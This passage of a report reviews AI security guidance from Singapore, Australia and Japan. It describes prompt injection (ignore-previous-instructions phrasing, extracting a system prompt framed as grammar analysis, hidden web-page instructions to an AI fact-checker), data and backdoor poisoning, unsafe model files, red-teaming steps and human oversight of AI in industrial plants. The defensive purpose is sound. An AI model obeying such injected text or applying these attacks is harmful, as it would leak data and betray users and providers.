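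The table does not show how likely any attack is. MITRE compiled ATLAS from real incidents, demonstrations by security teams and academic research on what is possible, but the printed table does not show which techniques came from which source. The agency also does not link the techniques to its fourteen guidelines. A reader who finds "cost harvesting" (running up the victim's computing bill) in the last row has to work out which guideline would help.

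### The fourteen guidelines

The agency names an attack for only some of the guidelines, so some of the matches below are inferences. Several guidelines protect against many attacks.

#### Planning and design

*Raise awareness and competency (1.1).* The owner trains everyone involved, including developers and senior leaders, in the security risks of AI. Training doesn't stop any particular attack, but a director who has never heard of prompt injection is unlikely to pay for protection against it, and may approve a system with access to patient records it shouldn't have.

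*Conduct security risk assessments (1.2).* This repeats the first of the four steps as a task for the planning stage. The owner models threats to the whole system, following industry standards or good practice.

#### Development

*Secure the supply chain (2.1).* The owner checks where training data, models, software libraries and connections to other services come from, and keeps checking while the system is in use. Suppliers should follow recognised standards, or the owner should manage the risk another way. The agency suggests inspecting code, checking components against databases of known flaws and asking for a software bill of materials, a list of everything that went into a program.

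This guideline addresses supply-chain compromise, and data poisoning when the data come from outside sources. The suggested checks work better on software than on models, since a database of known flaws will not reveal a backdoor that someone recently trained into a model. Wong Onn Chee, who helps lead OWASP's Singapore chapter, said at the event where Loh spoke that users of closed models depend entirely on the vendor to deal with supply-chain flaws.

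*Consider security when choosing a model (2.2).* The owner weighs how complex a model is, how well people can explain its results and how sensitive its training data are. The agency gives the example that language models can be vulnerable to manipulated inputs. If the clinics only need to sort messages into bookings, prescriptions and complaints, a small classifier would be enough. It doesn't follow written instructions, so prompt injection wouldn't work on it, although a crafted message might still make it choose the wrong category. This may be the least expensive of the fourteen protections, but the owner can only use it before committing to a model.

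*Identify, track and protect AI assets (2.3).* The owner keeps an inventory of models, data, prompts, logs and assessments, controls their versions and can show that each is authentic. Assessments need protection because a good risk assessment lists the system's weak points. The guideline is meant to counter theft and tampering. Version control also lets the owner go back to an earlier copy after data poisoning.

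*Secure the development environment (2.4).* The owner restricts access, records activity, separates development from other environments and uses secure default settings. The agency says these measures should prevent an intruder from poisoning the training data, stealing the model or exposing personal information. They would not help if developers unknowingly download poisoned data, which the supply-chain checks are meant to cover.

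#### Deployment

*Secure the deployment infrastructure (3.1).* The same measures, plus firewalls, apply to the servers that run the finished system. They protect against ordinary intrusion and theft of the model file. If the owner rents a model, most of this infrastructure belongs to the vendor, and the owner secures only the application around the model.

*Establish incident management procedures (3.2).* The owner prepares plans for responding to an incident, escalating it and repairing the damage. The agency intends these plans to cover incidents ranging from a malfunctioning chatbot to the disruption of critical infrastructure. They limit the harm from attacks that succeed. The clinics, for example, should know who may switch the chatbot off on a Sunday and how patients will book without it.

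*Release responsibly (3.3).* Under this guideline, the owner puts a system into service only after "appropriate and effective" security checks. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore gives misuse, data breaches and manipulation of the model as the reasons. The guideline doesn't name any type of test, but the agency's launch announcement listed benchmarking and red-teaming (attacking the system to find its weaknesses) under this stage.

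#### Operations and maintenance

*Monitor inputs (4.1).* The owner may wish to monitor and log queries and prompts. The agency warns that, for privacy reasons, outside providers such as the vendor of a rented model might not keep these logs. The guideline is meant to counter evasion and prompt injection, and logs could also reveal the long series of queries that extraction requires. The clinics' logs would contain patients' messages, however, so attackers might try to steal them. That is presumably why the agency includes logs among the assets to protect.

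*Monitor outputs and behaviour (4.2).* The owner looks for unusual behaviour that could point to an intrusion, a compromised model or data drift. This is the main chance to catch a poisoned model that passed its pre-release tests. The agency sensibly wants owners to notice problems "whether caused by adversarial attacks or otherwise", since a wrong answer looks the same in either case.

*Take a secure-by-design approach to updates and continuous learning (4.3).* New data or a new version of the model can change how the system behaves, and new data also give an attacker another chance to poison it. In this guideline, the agency asks owners only to make sure they have considered and managed the risks of updates. It does not tell them here to test the system again, which the NSA had recommended six months earlier.

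*Establish a vulnerability disclosure process (4.4).* The owner gives users a way to report anything worrying, and someone needs to read the reports. Monitoring misses some attacks, and a patient who sees a stranger's name in a reply may be the first to notice one.

#### End of life

*Dispose of data and models properly (5.1).* The owner destroys both in line with the relevant standards or regulations. Organisations used to wiping old customer records may overlook that a retired model can be confidential too. The model may reproduce pieces of its training data, and an attacker with a discarded copy has unlimited time to use membership inference on it. The joint guidelines of 2023 had no separate stage for disposal.

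### What the Guidelines leave out

The agency's exclusions are AI safety, fairness, transparency, inclusion, and the misuse of AI in cyberattacks, misinformation, disinformation and deepfake scams. It adds that some recommended actions may overlap with these subjects.

The agency also excludes "cybersecurity risks introduced by AI systems", which is puzzling because it warns in the same document that adopting AI can introduce security risks to a company's other systems and give attackers a new way into them. Perhaps the agency means cases where an AI system works normally but creates a weakness elsewhere, such as a coding assistant that writes an insecure website. In that case, an attack that goes through a chatbot to reach the customer database would still be within scope. The agency does not explain the distinction, and an owner would do well to assess both kinds of risk.

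The boundary between security and safety is also less clear than the list of exclusions suggests. Wong gave the audience an example in which an intern asks a company's assistant, which searches shared files, for a sample financial report based on the latest one approved by the chief financial officer. If the assistant can read files that the intern cannot, its answer may contain confidential figures. It is debatable whether this is a security failure, because the intern wanted a template and was not attacking anyone.

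Under the definition that Martinez del Rincon and colleagues use, it is not, because nobody acted with malicious intent. In Annex A, too, adversarial threats come from people who mean to cause harm. But the agency's glossary points the other way. It defines a data breach as an attacker's unauthorised access to confidential data, and data leakage as *unintentional* exposure outside the intended environment. The introduction to the Guidelines lists both among the risks of adopting AI. Loh likewise defines AI security as protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability, which does not require an attacker. (The ATLAS matrix muddies the matter further by listing "LLM data leakage" among the techniques that attackers use.)

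On balance, the leak falls within the Guidelines. The remedy would be the same even if it didn't, because the assistant should retrieve only files that the person asking is allowed to open. That control protects against the leak whether the intern makes the request innocently or dishonestly.

If the assistant had instead invented the figures, the problem would be one of safety or reliability, because no confidential information would have leaked and nobody would have tampered with the system. Loh calls hallucinations and offensive output important but gives them less attention. Monitoring outputs might still catch the invented figures, which is the kind of overlap the agency had in mind.

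### Inside the Companion Guide

The Companion Guide turns the fourteen guidelines into 51 "treatment controls", according to Loh. It is for decision-makers, developers and security teams, who choose and adapt controls to suit the threats they face. The numbering follows the Guidelines, so control 2.1.2 is the second control under guideline 2.1, which covers the supply chain. Baker McKenzie describes the draft as a set of checklists, one for each lifecycle stage, with a detailed walkthrough and examples of how to apply the controls.

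Loh showed how an owner might fill in the checklist for a chatbot that looks up relevant documents and passes them to a language model along with the user's question. The documents came from official websites, and the owner rented the model from a cloud provider. The checklist has columns for "yes", "no" and "not applicable", and a space to describe what the owner did. Loh's example answers "yes" to five controls:

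| Control | What the owner did |
| --- | --- |
| 2.1.2: Ensure that data, models and libraries come from trusted sources | Recorded the sources in a model card, a short description of the model, its data and its tests |
| 2.2.3: Consider model hardening | Wrote a system prompt, the standing instructions to the model, that limits what it may answer |
| 3.3.2: Benchmark and test models before use | Tested ordinary questions, potentially problematic inputs and complex questions on the chatbot's subject |
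| 4.1.1: Monitor inputs for possible attacks and suspicious activity | Installed a gateway that detects and filters prompt injections |
| 4.2.2: Ensure adequate human oversight to verify outputs where viable | Had the system manager review the logs regularly for odd responses |

The chatbot also limits how many requests it accepts in a given time, as a protection against denial of service.

The example is more useful than the Guidelines alone because it shows a small organisation what an adequate answer might look like. The controls also back each other up. If a prompt injection gets past the gateway, the system prompt may still block it, and if that fails too, the manager may find the strange reply in the logs, though only after the user has read it. That might be acceptable for a chatbot that draws on public websites, since it has little confidential information to reveal, but it would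 be a poor arrangement for the clinics.

Some of the answers are weak evidence of security. The model card records that the sources are trusted, but someone still has to decide what makes a source trustworthy, a question Wong put to the audience about models from the public repository Hugging Face. Loh's example also counts a system prompt as model hardening, which is more doubtful evidence. When presenting OWASP's 2025 list, Wong warned that owners should not use a system prompt as a security control or rely on it for strict control of a model's behaviour. But the control only requires the owner to "consider" hardening, so "yes" is a correct answer whether or not the system prompt hardens the model.

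### The objection that nobody can check compliance

The wording of that control reflects a general weakness of the Guidelines, which set no minimum standard. An auditor can find out whether a company has a gateway for filtering prompts, but cannot use the Guidelines to decide whether the gateway is good enough. The owner's reasonable judgment determines which tests are "appropriate" and what oversight is "adequate". A careful company and a careless one could therefore both say they follow Singapore's advice, and a customer would have trouble telling them apart.

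The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore deliberately made the advice non-prescriptive, reasoning that no single solution fits everyone because AI has many uses and is still developing. This is reasonable, since a rule strict enough for a hospital's diagnostic system would waste money if applied to a shop's product finder, and a rule that suited both would require very little. Detailed rules also become outdated. A requirement written for chatbots in 2024 might not have covered the agents that companies began to use soon afterwards.

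But the variety of uses is a better argument against uniform rules than against checkable ones, because a rule can depend on the circumstances and still be precise. *Generative AI*, part of a catalogue of controls from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, bases its requirements on the sensitivity of the data. If an application sends confidential data to an outside AI service, the model must be hosted in Singapore and the provider must make a legally binding commitment to retain none of the data. A reviewer can check both requirements by finding out where the servers are and reading the contract. GovTech probably has an easier job, because the data already carry one of a few official classifications. Private companies share no such scheme, so the Cyber Security Agency would have had to invent one.

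Britain also keeps its advice separate from the means of checking compliance. *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, written by Sotiropoulos for the British government, explains how organisations can meet a voluntary British code and lists both Singapore documents among its references. The code is firmer than Singapore's Guidelines because organisations are expected to follow its recommendations unless they do not apply to the kind of model in use. The guide does not cover how to verify that an organisation has followed them. Sotiropoulos leaves this to the certification industry and to standards bodies, which write separate specifications for assessors. Organisations also have some flexibility because "regularly" can mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk.

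The Singapore agency seems to have intended a similar division of labour. In January 2025, Loh listed two further lines of work: helping to write technical references and standards, and adapting the controls to higher-risk sectors. The agency also awards certification marks to organisations that pass an assessment. Until an owner seeks certification or signs a contract that demands specific controls, the completed checklist is a record for the owner's own use. Its most informative column describes what the owner did, and a customer comparing two suppliers would benefit from asking to see it.

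## 2025 to January 2026: Australian guidance on data, supply chains, industrial systems and small business

Singapore covered every stage of an AI system's life in a pair of documents. Australia also started with general advice, in *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, but each of its next publications covered one part of AI security.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) announced the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) on 23 May 2025. The directorate's own *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), which deals with supply chains, followed on 16 October. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) came out on 3 December, and the directorate's *Artificial Intelligence for Small Business* came out on 14 January 2026.

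| Subject and date | Lead agency | Partners | Main readers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data, May 2025 | NSA (United States) | CISA and the FBI; Australia, New Zealand, Britain | Organisations that use AI in their operations |
| Supply chains, October 2025 | Australian Signals Directorate | None at first; since March 2026 Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States | Organisations that develop or deploy AI |
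| Industrial systems, December 2025 | CISA (United States), with the Australian Signals Directorate | The NSA and the FBI; Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Britain | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure |
| Small business, January 2026 | Australian Signals Directorate | New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre; the Council of Small Business Organisations Australia | Small firms that use AI over the internet |

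American agencies led two of the four publications in the series, so it is less Australian than it appears on the Directorate's website. Singapore and Japan signed only the supply-chain guidance, and not until the Directorate revised it.

### Data security

The data guidance recommends ten practices. Organisations should know where their data came from, check that nobody has altered it, sign each revision, process it on trusted infrastructure, classify it and restrict access, encrypt it, store it on certified devices, mask personal details, erase old drives properly and keep reassessing the risks. Most of this applies to any sensitive data. The first three practices matter more for AI, because altered training data can change what the system does.

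A company training a camera system to tell weeds from wheat might use a public dataset that is a long list of web addresses, each pointing to a photograph. If some of the websites have closed since the curator made the list, anyone can buy their expired domains and put different pictures at the old addresses. This is called *split-view poisoning* because the curator and the later user see different data. The NSA and its partners estimate that buying enough expired domains to poison such a dataset would cost roughly $1,000 in many cases, and $60 for COYO-700M.

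A hash stops this attack. The curator calculates a hash of every photograph when making the list, and the company calculates it again after downloading. If the two hashes differ, somebody has changed the file and the company throws it away. The check can't distinguish an attack from a harmless change, so it also rejects a photograph that the website's owner has resized.

An intruder who can replace a dataset on the curator's website can probably replace the published hash too. A digital signature lets the company detect this. The curator signs the hash with a private key that nobody else holds, and the company checks the signature with the matching public key. The intruder can calculate a new hash for the altered file but can't sign it without the private key. The agencies recommend signature methods that should withstand quantum computers, and want whoever revises the data to sign the revision.

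To track changes to the data over time, the agencies describe keeping provenance records in a signed ledger, where people can add entries but can't remove any without leaving a trace. If someone at the company crops a photograph, the cropped version is added as a new entry with a note of the change. Before each training run, the company checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, it stops the run and audits the whole database. If a model starts misidentifying thistles as wheat, the company can also use the ledger to help trace which source or employee supplied the bad pictures.

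None of these tools can detect whether the data were sound to begin with. Wikipedia, for example, publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month at known times. An attacker who edits pages just before a snapshot can get false text into it before volunteers notice, and the agencies cite an analysis that found up to 6.5% of Wikipedia could be altered this way. The snapshot will still match its hash, because the hash was computed from the poisoned text. Similarly, if an employee with a valid key signs mislabelled photographs, the signature will be valid. For snapshots, the agencies suggest varying the order in which pages are copied, or freezing edits long enough for someone to review them, but they concede that reviewers may miss subtle changes.

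Data collected by crawling the open web is harder still to verify, because there is no curator and no original version to hash. The agencies suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many separate websites. They recommend that organisations without the resources to check such data avoid it for now. The weed company can do this by photographing fields itself, but a firm that rents a language model has no such choice, because the developer has already trained the model. The agencies tell such firms to seek a formal certification that the training data contained no known compromised material, but a developer could honestly sign one without having checked the data thoroughly.

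The second risk area, maliciously modified data, covers poisoning more generally. It also includes duplicates and statistical bias, which can occur without an attacker. The agencies advise owners to look for statistically odd records before training, filter them out, and consider combining several models so that the others can outvote a poisoned one. They also suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples, if there are few of them.

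Research published five months later casts doubt on that last suggestion, at least for backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the poison made up 0.00016% of the training text. A likely explanation is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't directly counteract the backdoor. A hundred documents were not enough, and in a separate experiment further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. Clean data can therefore help,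 but an owner can't rely on volume alone.

The third area is data drift. As a rule of thumb, the agencies say that slow change suggests drift and sudden change suggests poisoning. One of their examples of drift is an exception, since a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres changes overnight. An attacker could also poison data slowly. The rule is useful for deciding what to investigate first, but a gradual decline is not enough reason to close an investigation. The agencies also advise verifying the model again whenever new data or user feedback is added, which is safer because it applies whatever the cause.

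### From repository to production: the supply-chain guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate issued its supply-chain guidance alone in October 2025 and revised it with seven foreign agencies on 5 March 2026. The Directorate's change list, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists new sections on quarantining data, testing models' performance and revising risk management. The guidance covers data, models, software, hardware and outside services, and pairs most risks with a "key question" such as "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?"

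Suppose the weed company downloads a general image model from a public repository and fine-tunes it on its own photographs, rather than training a model from scratch.

In the current text, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) recommends that a company choose a reputable source before downloading a model, but still treat everything from the web as untrusted. The company should look for a model whose publisher lists the sources of the training data and the model's known limitations, ideally in an AI version of the software bill of materials. It should also consider who controls the publisher and whether that might change.

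Next, the company chooses a model file. Many developers save models in pickle, a Python file format that can run hidden instructions when someone loads the file. Safer formats hold only the model's numbers, and the Directorate sees few significant drawbacks to them. *PickleBall* (2025) found that repositories often still keep the pickle file for old users after adding a safe one, and that popular repositories offering both had 1.70 billion downloads a month. *DITTO* (2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created on the Hugging Face platform between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle models in 929 of them. If the company can choose, it should take the safer format, which removes a whole class of attack.

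When the file arrives, the company compares its hash or signature with the publisher's. The Directorate acknowledges that this check shows only that the file matches what the publisher released. It would not detect a backdoor that was already in the publisher's copy.

Organisations should then scan the file for malware. Ordinary antivirus software may miss malware hidden in a model's weights, so the Directorate suggests scanners made for models, though it adds that their effectiveness can be hard to verify. *DITTO* supports this caution, having found that existing scanners did not follow one pickle feature that lets a file reach dangerous functions indirectly. The new section on quarantine concerns data, which organisations should keep on isolated machines until automated tests are complete. It makes sense to quarantine the model too, as the NSA's 2024 deployment guidance recommended.

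The company then tests whether the model does what it should. Poor or erratic results may point to poisoning, but good results don't rule out a backdoor, since the tests may not include its trigger. The test pictures also need protection, because an attacker who alters them can make a bad model look good. For more assurance, the company could train several models and compare their answers, though according to the revised text this may be impractical for lower-risk uses. It could also prune or compress the model, which can break up hidden malware but often makes the model perform somewhat worse.

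If the company fine-tunes the model on its own photographs, all the advice on data applies too. The company also needs to check the software around the model. In 2024, attackers compromised a published AI library, and people who installed it unknowingly installed a cryptocurrency miner as well. The company should keep a list of its software components, scan them and give each only the permissions it needs.

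A model that passes the tests goes into a registry of approved versions. It should reach the sprayers in the field only after that, and the company then monitors its inputs and outputs and repeats the tests from time to time. If the publisher updates the model, the process starts again.

None of these checks would catch everything on its own, and the Directorate leaves each organisation to decide which to do first. The obvious checks for a small team to start with are the source, file format, hash and registry, since they need little expertise. Scanning and adversarial testing take more skill. The Directorate also suggests rebuilding a model from its components, but few buyers could do this with a large model.

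The guidance is weaker on how often these attacks happen. The October version cited unnamed research in which around 25% of organisations had been victims of data poisoning, and unnamed surveys in which around 65% had suffered an AI-related data leak and 13% had reported breaches of their AI systems. In March the Directorate removed the figures without giving a reason, replacing the 25% with "several organisations". The 25% figure was hard to believe, because the Directorate describes poisoning as difficult to detect and most victims would presumably not know.

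### AI in industrial systems

Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitor or control physical plant, such as waterworks pumps or power station turbines. In the December 2025 principles, "safety" means not injuring people or damaging property. The four principles are to understand AI, consider whether the plant needs it, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

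The advice on oversight is stricter than anything in the Directorate's general guidance. Operators should limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, a person who can intervene before the system acts. CISA and its partners also say that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Language models can produce plausible but false readings, and developers usually build some randomness into the models' answers, so the same input can produce different advice. An office worker can correct a chatbot's mistake the next morning, but a model that opens the wrong valve may cause harm before the operator knows about it.

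How much oversight a system needs depends on what it does. If a maintenance model only recommends replacing a bearing, its recommendation can go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. If AI adjusts the controls itself, the agencies want a person to step in under certain conditions, for example when a reading crosses a safety threshold or conflicts with another sensor's.

Fallback requirements are stricter for industrial systems than for small businesses because a shop can turn off a faulty chatbot and answer the telephone, but a city's water supply has to keep running. The agencies call for every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and for operators to decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before they switch. The plant's incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI system.

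Both safeguards depend on people, and the agencies recognise that AI can make people worse at the job. Staff who rely on a model for years may forget how to run the equipment by hand, so they need continued training in manual operation and in checking the model against other instruments or their own senses. False alarms are another problem. Suppose a company checks 1,000 generators each month and five are about to fail. A model that catches all five but wrongly flags 2% of the healthy ones will raise about 25 alarms, 20 of them false. After a few months, a tired operator may start to ignore them. The agencies therefore ask operators to compare the rate of false alarms with the rate of real faults before they trust a system.

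The agencies also prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system and the AI system has no standing connection back in. An attacker who takes over the AI system then gets a copy of the sensor readings but no route to the plant's equipment. This design suits a model that predicts failures from sensor data. It offers much less protection if the model sends commands to the equipment, because those commands require a connection into the plant.

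Manufacturers may make some of these decisions for the operator, because some industrial devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. Operators should demand details of these features in their contracts, ask whether the device can run without the vendor's cloud, and keep the ability to switch the AI off.

The advice is strict but voluntary, and the terms "limit" and "use caution" still allow an operator to put AI in control. The agencies also note that international AI standards fit office systems better than industrial ones, and that it is unclear whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for industrial systems. An operator who wants to prove to a regulator that an AI controller is safe will find few agreed tests to cite.

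### Small businesses

The small-business guide is for owners and staff who use services such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot. It covers data leaks, unreliable or manipulated answers, and weaknesses in suppliers, with one case for each:

- In early 2025, a contractor for an Australian organisation uploaded names, contact details and health records of people involved in a government program to an AI system.
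- In 2025, a lawyer filed a court document with false cases that an AI system had invented, and afterwards lost the right to run a law practice.
- In April 2024, an education business discovered that a hacker had exposed data on tens of thousands of students, parents and staff through a flaw for which a patch already existed.

Two of these cases involved mistakes by people using AI, and the third involved ordinary unpatched software. None was an attack on an AI model. The guide explains prompt injection but includes no case of it. That emphasis is probably right for a small firm, which is more likely to lose data through an employee's mistake than through prompt injection.

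The Australian Signals Directorate acknowledges that small businesses may lack resources and technical expertise. Whether they can follow the advice depends on the step. For example, the owner of a bookkeeping firm with five staff and no security specialist can write a one-page rule about which client details must never go into a chatbot, remove names before uploading a spreadsheet, and have someone check every answer that matters. Finding the setting that stops the vendor from training on the firm's data might take half an hour. These steps would have prevented the first two cases.

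Other steps depend on the vendor. Several of the nine items on the guide's checklist involve confirming where data are stored, who owns them and whether the vendor is committed to security. A bookkeeper can read the vendor's terms and look for a certificate under a recognised framework, which the checklist suggests as evidence, but checking whether the vendor keeps to those terms is harder. The guide also calls for contracts with clauses on data protection, breach notification and guaranteed uptime, but a five-person firm will usually have to take the vendor's standard terms.

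A few steps need skills the firm doesn't have. Monitoring an AI system for "unusual patterns or anomalies" requires some idea of what is usual and access to logs that a cheap subscription may not include. Encryption and role-based access rules are manageable if the firm's software already provides them, but otherwise require outside help. The guide's advice to have a qualified person review legal, medical or financial answers before anyone acts on them is hard to apply to a website chatbot, which also answers customers outside working hours, so the firm would do better to stop it from answering tax questions.

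So a careful owner can carry out the parts of the guide that address the most common mistakes, but has to pay for help with the rest or take it on trust. Firms that pay an outside company to run their computers could hand it the technical items. The Australian Signals Directorate publishes questions to ask such companies, and its *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (July 2026) refers small firms to those questions. The July guide is about criminals who use AI, so it doesn't replace the January one.

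### Later in 2026

Much of the Directorate's AI guidance after March 2026 concerned attackers or defenders who use AI, but one such publication also touches on securing an organisation's own systems. In August, the Directorate and the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) issued guidance for boards, which Gliddon (2026), in *ASD issues boards with frontier AI cybersecurity guidance*, described as focused on the threats from advanced AI. The AICD says directors should also ask whether the company relies on vendors without enough oversight, including of their foreign ownership, and it applies this question to suppliers of AI models.

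The new guidance on securing AI itself was mostly about AI agents, beginning with joint advice in May. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026, is for organisations that test the cyber security capabilities of models and agents, sometimes with the models' safeguards turned off. It explains how to keep the models and agents contained during the tests.

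## 2024 to March 2026: Japan's guidance, from attack catalogues to a technical guideline

A Japanese company has at least four documents to read, whereas Singapore's agency put its advice into a matching pair. The communications ministry (MIC) and the economy ministry (METI) set out general duties in their AI Guidelines for Business. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026) lists attacks, and the institute's red-teaming guide explains how an organisation can try them on its own system. Most of the advice on defences is in MIC's *Guidelines on Technical Measures to Ensure the Security of AI* (2026), which the ministry published only in Japanese.

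| Document | Issued by | Editions | Main readers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Guidelines for Business | MIC and METI | April 2024, March 2025, March 2026 | Developers, providers and business users of AI |
| Red-teaming guide | Japan AI Safety Institute | 2024, since revised | Developers and providers |
| Attack catalogue | Japan AI Safety Institute | March 2025, April 2026 | Researchers, developers, security staff and policymakers |
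| Technical guideline | MIC | March 2026 | Developers and providers |

### Duties by role: the AI Guidelines for Business

The two ministries published version 1.0 of the AI Guidelines for Business on 19 April 2024 and version 1.1 on 28 March 2025, according to Trend Micro's *「AI事業者ガイドライン」から読み解くAI利用時のセキュリティ対策* (2025). Version 1.2 followed on 31 March 2026. *The "AI Guidelines for Business (Ver1.2)" for fiscal year 2025 were published* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Kitahama Partners, describes the guidelines as soft law with no penalties, but increasingly a de facto standard in Japan.

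The guidelines distinguish three roles. A *developer* builds an AI system, a *provider* offers a service that includes one, and a *business user* uses AI in its own operations. Suppose one company trains a language model, a software firm uses it to build an assistant for handling insurance claims, and an insurer gives the assistant to its staff. In Singapore, the insurer would be the system owner and would have to work out which of the fourteen guidelines it could carry out itself. Japan's guidance has a separate appendix for each of the three companies' roles, and another for management.

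Security is a principle for all three. The ministries define it as dealing with risks such as vulnerabilities in AI systems and attacks from outside, and the Japan AI Safety Institute uses the same wording. The ministries outline methods in the appendices and ask each business to match its protection to the risks of each service.

Version 1.2 added warnings about newer systems. AI agents and robots take in data by more routes, which gives attackers more opportunities to poison it. An agent that works with outside cloud services might send internal data to them if someone exploits a flaw. Robots may store personal information, so owners should erase it, along with any copies in the cloud, before scrapping the machine. Kitahama Partners also list a warning that attackers can use agents to write malware more easily.

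The software firm in the example learns from this that it has a duty, but not how to stop an instruction hidden in a claimant's email. MIC refers readers to its technical guideline for specific methods.

### The attack catalogue

The catalogue covers only attacks that interfere with a model's training or operation, or that exploit or alter its inputs or outputs. It includes data poisoning and extraction, but leaves out the theft of a model through a flaw in a network device, because an intruder could steal any other file in the same way.

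A 2025 paper by Kiribuchi and colleagues explains the first edition in detail. They place their eleven types of attack on a diagram of an AI system that separates the environment where developers train the model from the one where it runs. They then link each attack to its effects (leaked information, a compromised system or wasted computing power), and link those effects to confidentiality, integrity or availability.

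Some of the eleven types rarely appear in guidance for managers. *Prompt stealing*, for example, means recovering a prompt that someone else wrote for a model. In a *Rowhammer* attack, the attacker accesses computer memory so rapidly that nearby bits flip, which can change a running model's parameters.

An attack can have several effects. *Model poisoning*, for example, means altering the model or the program that trains it. The institute links it to malfunctions, wasted computing power and leaked training data. A hospital most worried about patient records can start with leaks and work back to the attacks that could cause them, including model poisoning, which it might otherwise have thought of only as a cause of wrong diagnoses.

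For the second edition, the institute added papers from recent international conferences. The catalogue relies on published research, so it covers possible attacks well but is a poor guide to which ones attackers usually use.

### From the catalogue to a red-team exercise

The institute also means the catalogue to supply ideas for red-teaming. Its guide covers systems that include a language model, or a model that handles images as well as text. The team plans an attack from the attacker's point of view, assesses the results and uses them to reduce the threat. For the claims assistant, the steps might look like this:

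1. *Write a risk scenario.* The team chooses a harm to test for, such as a stranger obtaining claimants' medical details.
2. *Write an attack scenario.* The team chooses a route to that harm. The catalogue is most useful here, since it shows which attacks can cause a leak.
3. *Attack.* Testers send the assistant emails with hidden instructions and record what it does.
4. *Assess the results.* The team works out which attacks succeeded and how much damage they would have done in real use.
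5. *Improve the system.* The provider fixes the weaknesses, and the testers try again.

MIC points out that the guide includes a case similar to one in the ministry's own guideline, so a provider can choose defences from the guideline and tests from the institute's guide. However, a failed attack is only weak evidence of security, because a different wording might have worked.

### How MIC came to write the technical guideline

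In June 2025 the cabinet gave MIC until the end of the fiscal year, in March 2026, to publish a guideline on generative AI and security. The ministry convened its AI Security Subcommittee in September. The minutes of the subcommittee's 5 December meeting list observers from METI, the education ministry, the Digital Agency, the National Cybersecurity Office and the Japan AI Safety Institute, although MIC alone issued the guideline. Two weeks before that meeting, the security company Mitsui Bussan Secure Directions had presented defences for language models and image classifiers, and the final guideline covers both subjects.

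Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) published a draft of the guideline on 26 December 2025 and took comments until 29 January 2026. It released the final version on 27 March (MIC, *Results of the public comment solicitation*, 2026). The guideline has a 23-page main text and an 18-page annex with examples of each defence.

### Systems and threats in scope

MIC defines security as a state in which nobody can manipulate an AI system into leaking confidential information, changing in unintended ways or stopping. The guideline mainly covers large language models and systems that include them. It excludes AI agents because MIC considers the technology to be changing too fast for a stable list of threats and defences. It does cover *orchestrators*, software that passes data between a model, databases and other tools according to a plan set in advance.

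MIC focuses mostly on prompt injection and denial of service because an attacker can carry out either one just by entering a prompt, which makes them more likely than attacks that require access to training data. This starting point is narrower than the institute's, but reasonable for a company that has to decide what to fix first.

MIC describes several forms of direct prompt injection. The attacker can tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions, pose as a security researcher who needs malware, or hide the request in character codes or in pictures made of text. A subtler method is to disguise the request as another task. A model that refuses to reveal its system prompt might still recite it when told to "analyse its grammar". MIC's example of indirect injection is a web page with a hidden instruction telling any AI fact-checker to declare the page true.

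Denial of service includes sponge attacks, which overload a model with computation. A prompt can also make the model produce endless text or call its tools repeatedly, which runs up the provider's bill. In another form, the attacker sends so many requests that the provider reaches its usage limit with the company that supplies the model, and other customers get no answers.

MIC deals more briefly with data poisoning, tampered models and extraction, which take more preparation or persistence. The annex also covers image classifiers, because attacks on them sometimes work on language models that accept images. In one example, faint noise on a picture of a "closed to vehicles" sign makes the classifier classify it as a 100 km/h speed limit. A developer can check for this by also running the classifier on a copy of the picture with fewer colours. Reducing the colours often removes the noise,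 so if the two results differ, someone may have tampered with the original.

### Measures for developers and providers

Developers' main task is to train the model further so that it resists malicious instructions. They can teach it to refuse harmful requests and to give the system prompt priority over text from users or outside sources. MIC notes that developers already use such training for AI safety in general, but warns that attackers write more cunning prompts than ordinary users do, so some systems will need stronger protection.

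MIC suggests Japanese tools and datasets for testing the result. The National Institute of Informatics ran an online game, *Ailbreak*, in which players attacked language models. It collected about 58,000 attempts, of which 8,911 (roughly 15%) succeeded, although this rate is a poor guide to how often attacks on a real service would succeed.

Providers have more to do, and MIC's annex gives examples for each measure:

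- *Strengthen the system prompt.* The provider defines the model's role, lists forbidden actions and tells it how to refuse. Passwords and access keys belong in a separate key management system, so that a leaked prompt does not expose them.
- *Check the user's prompt.* A blocklist rejects prompts with forbidden phrases such as "drop table", a command that deletes part of a database. A *guardrail* model, a second language model, judges whether a prompt is malicious.
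- *Check and label outside data.* The provider runs similar checks on web pages, emails and documents, and marks them so that the main model can distinguish them from the user's request.
- *Check the output.* The provider looks for information that should not leave the system, and limits what the model can put into commands for other software.
- *Limit permissions.* The orchestrator and the user get access only to what they need.

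MIC matches the measures to the main attacks as follows:

| Measure | Role | Direct prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection | Denial of service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
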